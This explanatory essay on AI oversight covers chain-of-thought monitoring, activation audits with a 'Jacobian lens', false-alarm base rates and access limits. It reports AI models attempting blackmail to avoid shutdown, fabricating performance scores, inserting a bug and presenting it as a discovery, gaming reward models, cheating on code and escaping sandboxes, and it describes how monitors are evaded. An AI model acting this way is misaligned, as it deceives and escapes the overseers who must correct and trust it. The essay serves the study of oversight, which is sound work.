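Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The monitor may have accepted an innocent explanation in the text, or models from one family may share blind spots. Other experiments suggest that reading the reasoning helps, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than monitoring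 actions and outputs alone. It would be sensible to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the two verdicts differ.

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a monitor might learn to fool it. The test models had known defects, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a leading model whose defects nobody has identified.

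### Audits of unwritten content

If a model's text is unreliable, auditors can look at its activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues audited several Claude models with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional".

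The researchers wanted to know whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. They removed the directions for about 30 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unchanged model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

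The model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test but mostly on something else. Even after "fake" and "experiment" were removed, the model declined in 93 per cent of runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The 13 blackmail attempts came from six closely related prompts, so they don't give a reliable rate for other situations. Some of them could also be a side effect, because removing "fake" and "experiment" might disturb reasoning unrelated to being tested.

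The words about leverage in the activations show that the model understood the situation, but they don't show that it had a plan. A human reader of those emails would also notice the opportunity for blackmail, and the unchanged model never took it.

The lens gives better evidence when its readings match what the model does next. An auditor asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. It showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, probably because the figures had to look plausible. In another case, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything suggesting deception. These are individual transcripts,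 chosen because the readings were striking. In the first case, comparing the file before and after the edit would have exposed the false scores without looking at the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the models that score its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model. The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared in its activations as it began to answer.

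In the second result, the words already appeared after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They could therefore reflect either an intention or a subject the model associates with coding. In both cases, the researchers also knew what had gone wrong and could choose suitable words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to choose words without that knowledge.

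Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens is enough. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, it might run without passing through the representations the lens reads, just as the model breaks lines without any number appearing in the lens. A plan built around a concept with no single-word name may not show up clearly either. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that enough selection pressure would push unwanted behaviour into this automatic processing, though he thinks auditors could still catch traces of the transition for now. Developers would create that pressure if they used a lens to decide which models to keep.

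### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden plans are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of cases contain a hidden plan, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 cases:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden plan | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden plan | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
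| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent:

$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.154.$$

If only one case in 1,000 contained a plan, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. Here the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whether plans are common or rare. The score is useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be real.

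A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. The two checks together would miss 19 plans instead of 10. But if both detectors react to the same misleading word, the second removes almost none of the false alarms. Two monitors built from the same family of models may make the same mistakes in this way.

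The best follow-up checks therefore use a different kind of evidence. An investigator can compare the model's actions with what its user authorised, and inspect the files it changed. Researchers can suppress the flagged concept in an isolated copy of the situation and see whether the action changes, as they did with planned rhymes. They can also remove whatever the model stood to gain. If it still behaves the same way, habit becomes a more likely explanation than planning. A person should still review any action that could do serious damage, even if its cause remains unclear.

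OpenAI now checks its models in stages of this kind, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes raise the first alarm, reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, other agents read the full transcript, and people respond to the remaining cases. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay shows that the system can catch an attack its designers already knew about, but it doesn't give the rate of false alarms. The 90 per cent in the invented example would be just as hard to establish for plans that nobody has seen before.

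### Measures that depend on the interpretation

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The model's activations and written reasoning can help with all three, but only if the harmful behaviour leaves a readable trace in them, which other measures do not require.

| Measure | What has to be true of the network | How the measure can fail |
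|---|---|---|
| Reading goals from activations | The behaviour depends on content the tool can read | The behaviour is automatic, or its key concept has no name |
| Reading written reasoning | The model writes down the revealing part accurately | The act needs few steps, or the text misleads |
| Testing behaviour | It behaves in tests as it does in use | The model recognises the test, or the test omits the relevant situation |
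| Limiting access | Nothing about goals or planning | The limits contain a flaw that the model finds |

Training can also change internal content directly. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested the model without interrupting it. When it had to report on work containing a fabricated bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. The interpretation was right on this task, since the improvement depended on content that was readable with the lens. In a second test, which used role-play with deceptive instructions, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the gain.

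Tests of behaviour detect harmful habits as readily as harmful plans. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on this kind of task, whatever mechanism produced it. The result would be more convincing if models couldn't distinguish tests from real use. In OpenAI's November study, as Exame reports it, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures exclude any suspicions the models didn't write down.

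An agent can't misuse a password or network connection it doesn't have, whether it would act from habit or as part of a plan. This protection depends on the limits being set up correctly. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured part of the network. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A more capable model will find more such flaws, so developers deciding how strong the limits must be need to know how well it can solve problems of this kind, which they can measure without settling whether it has a goal.
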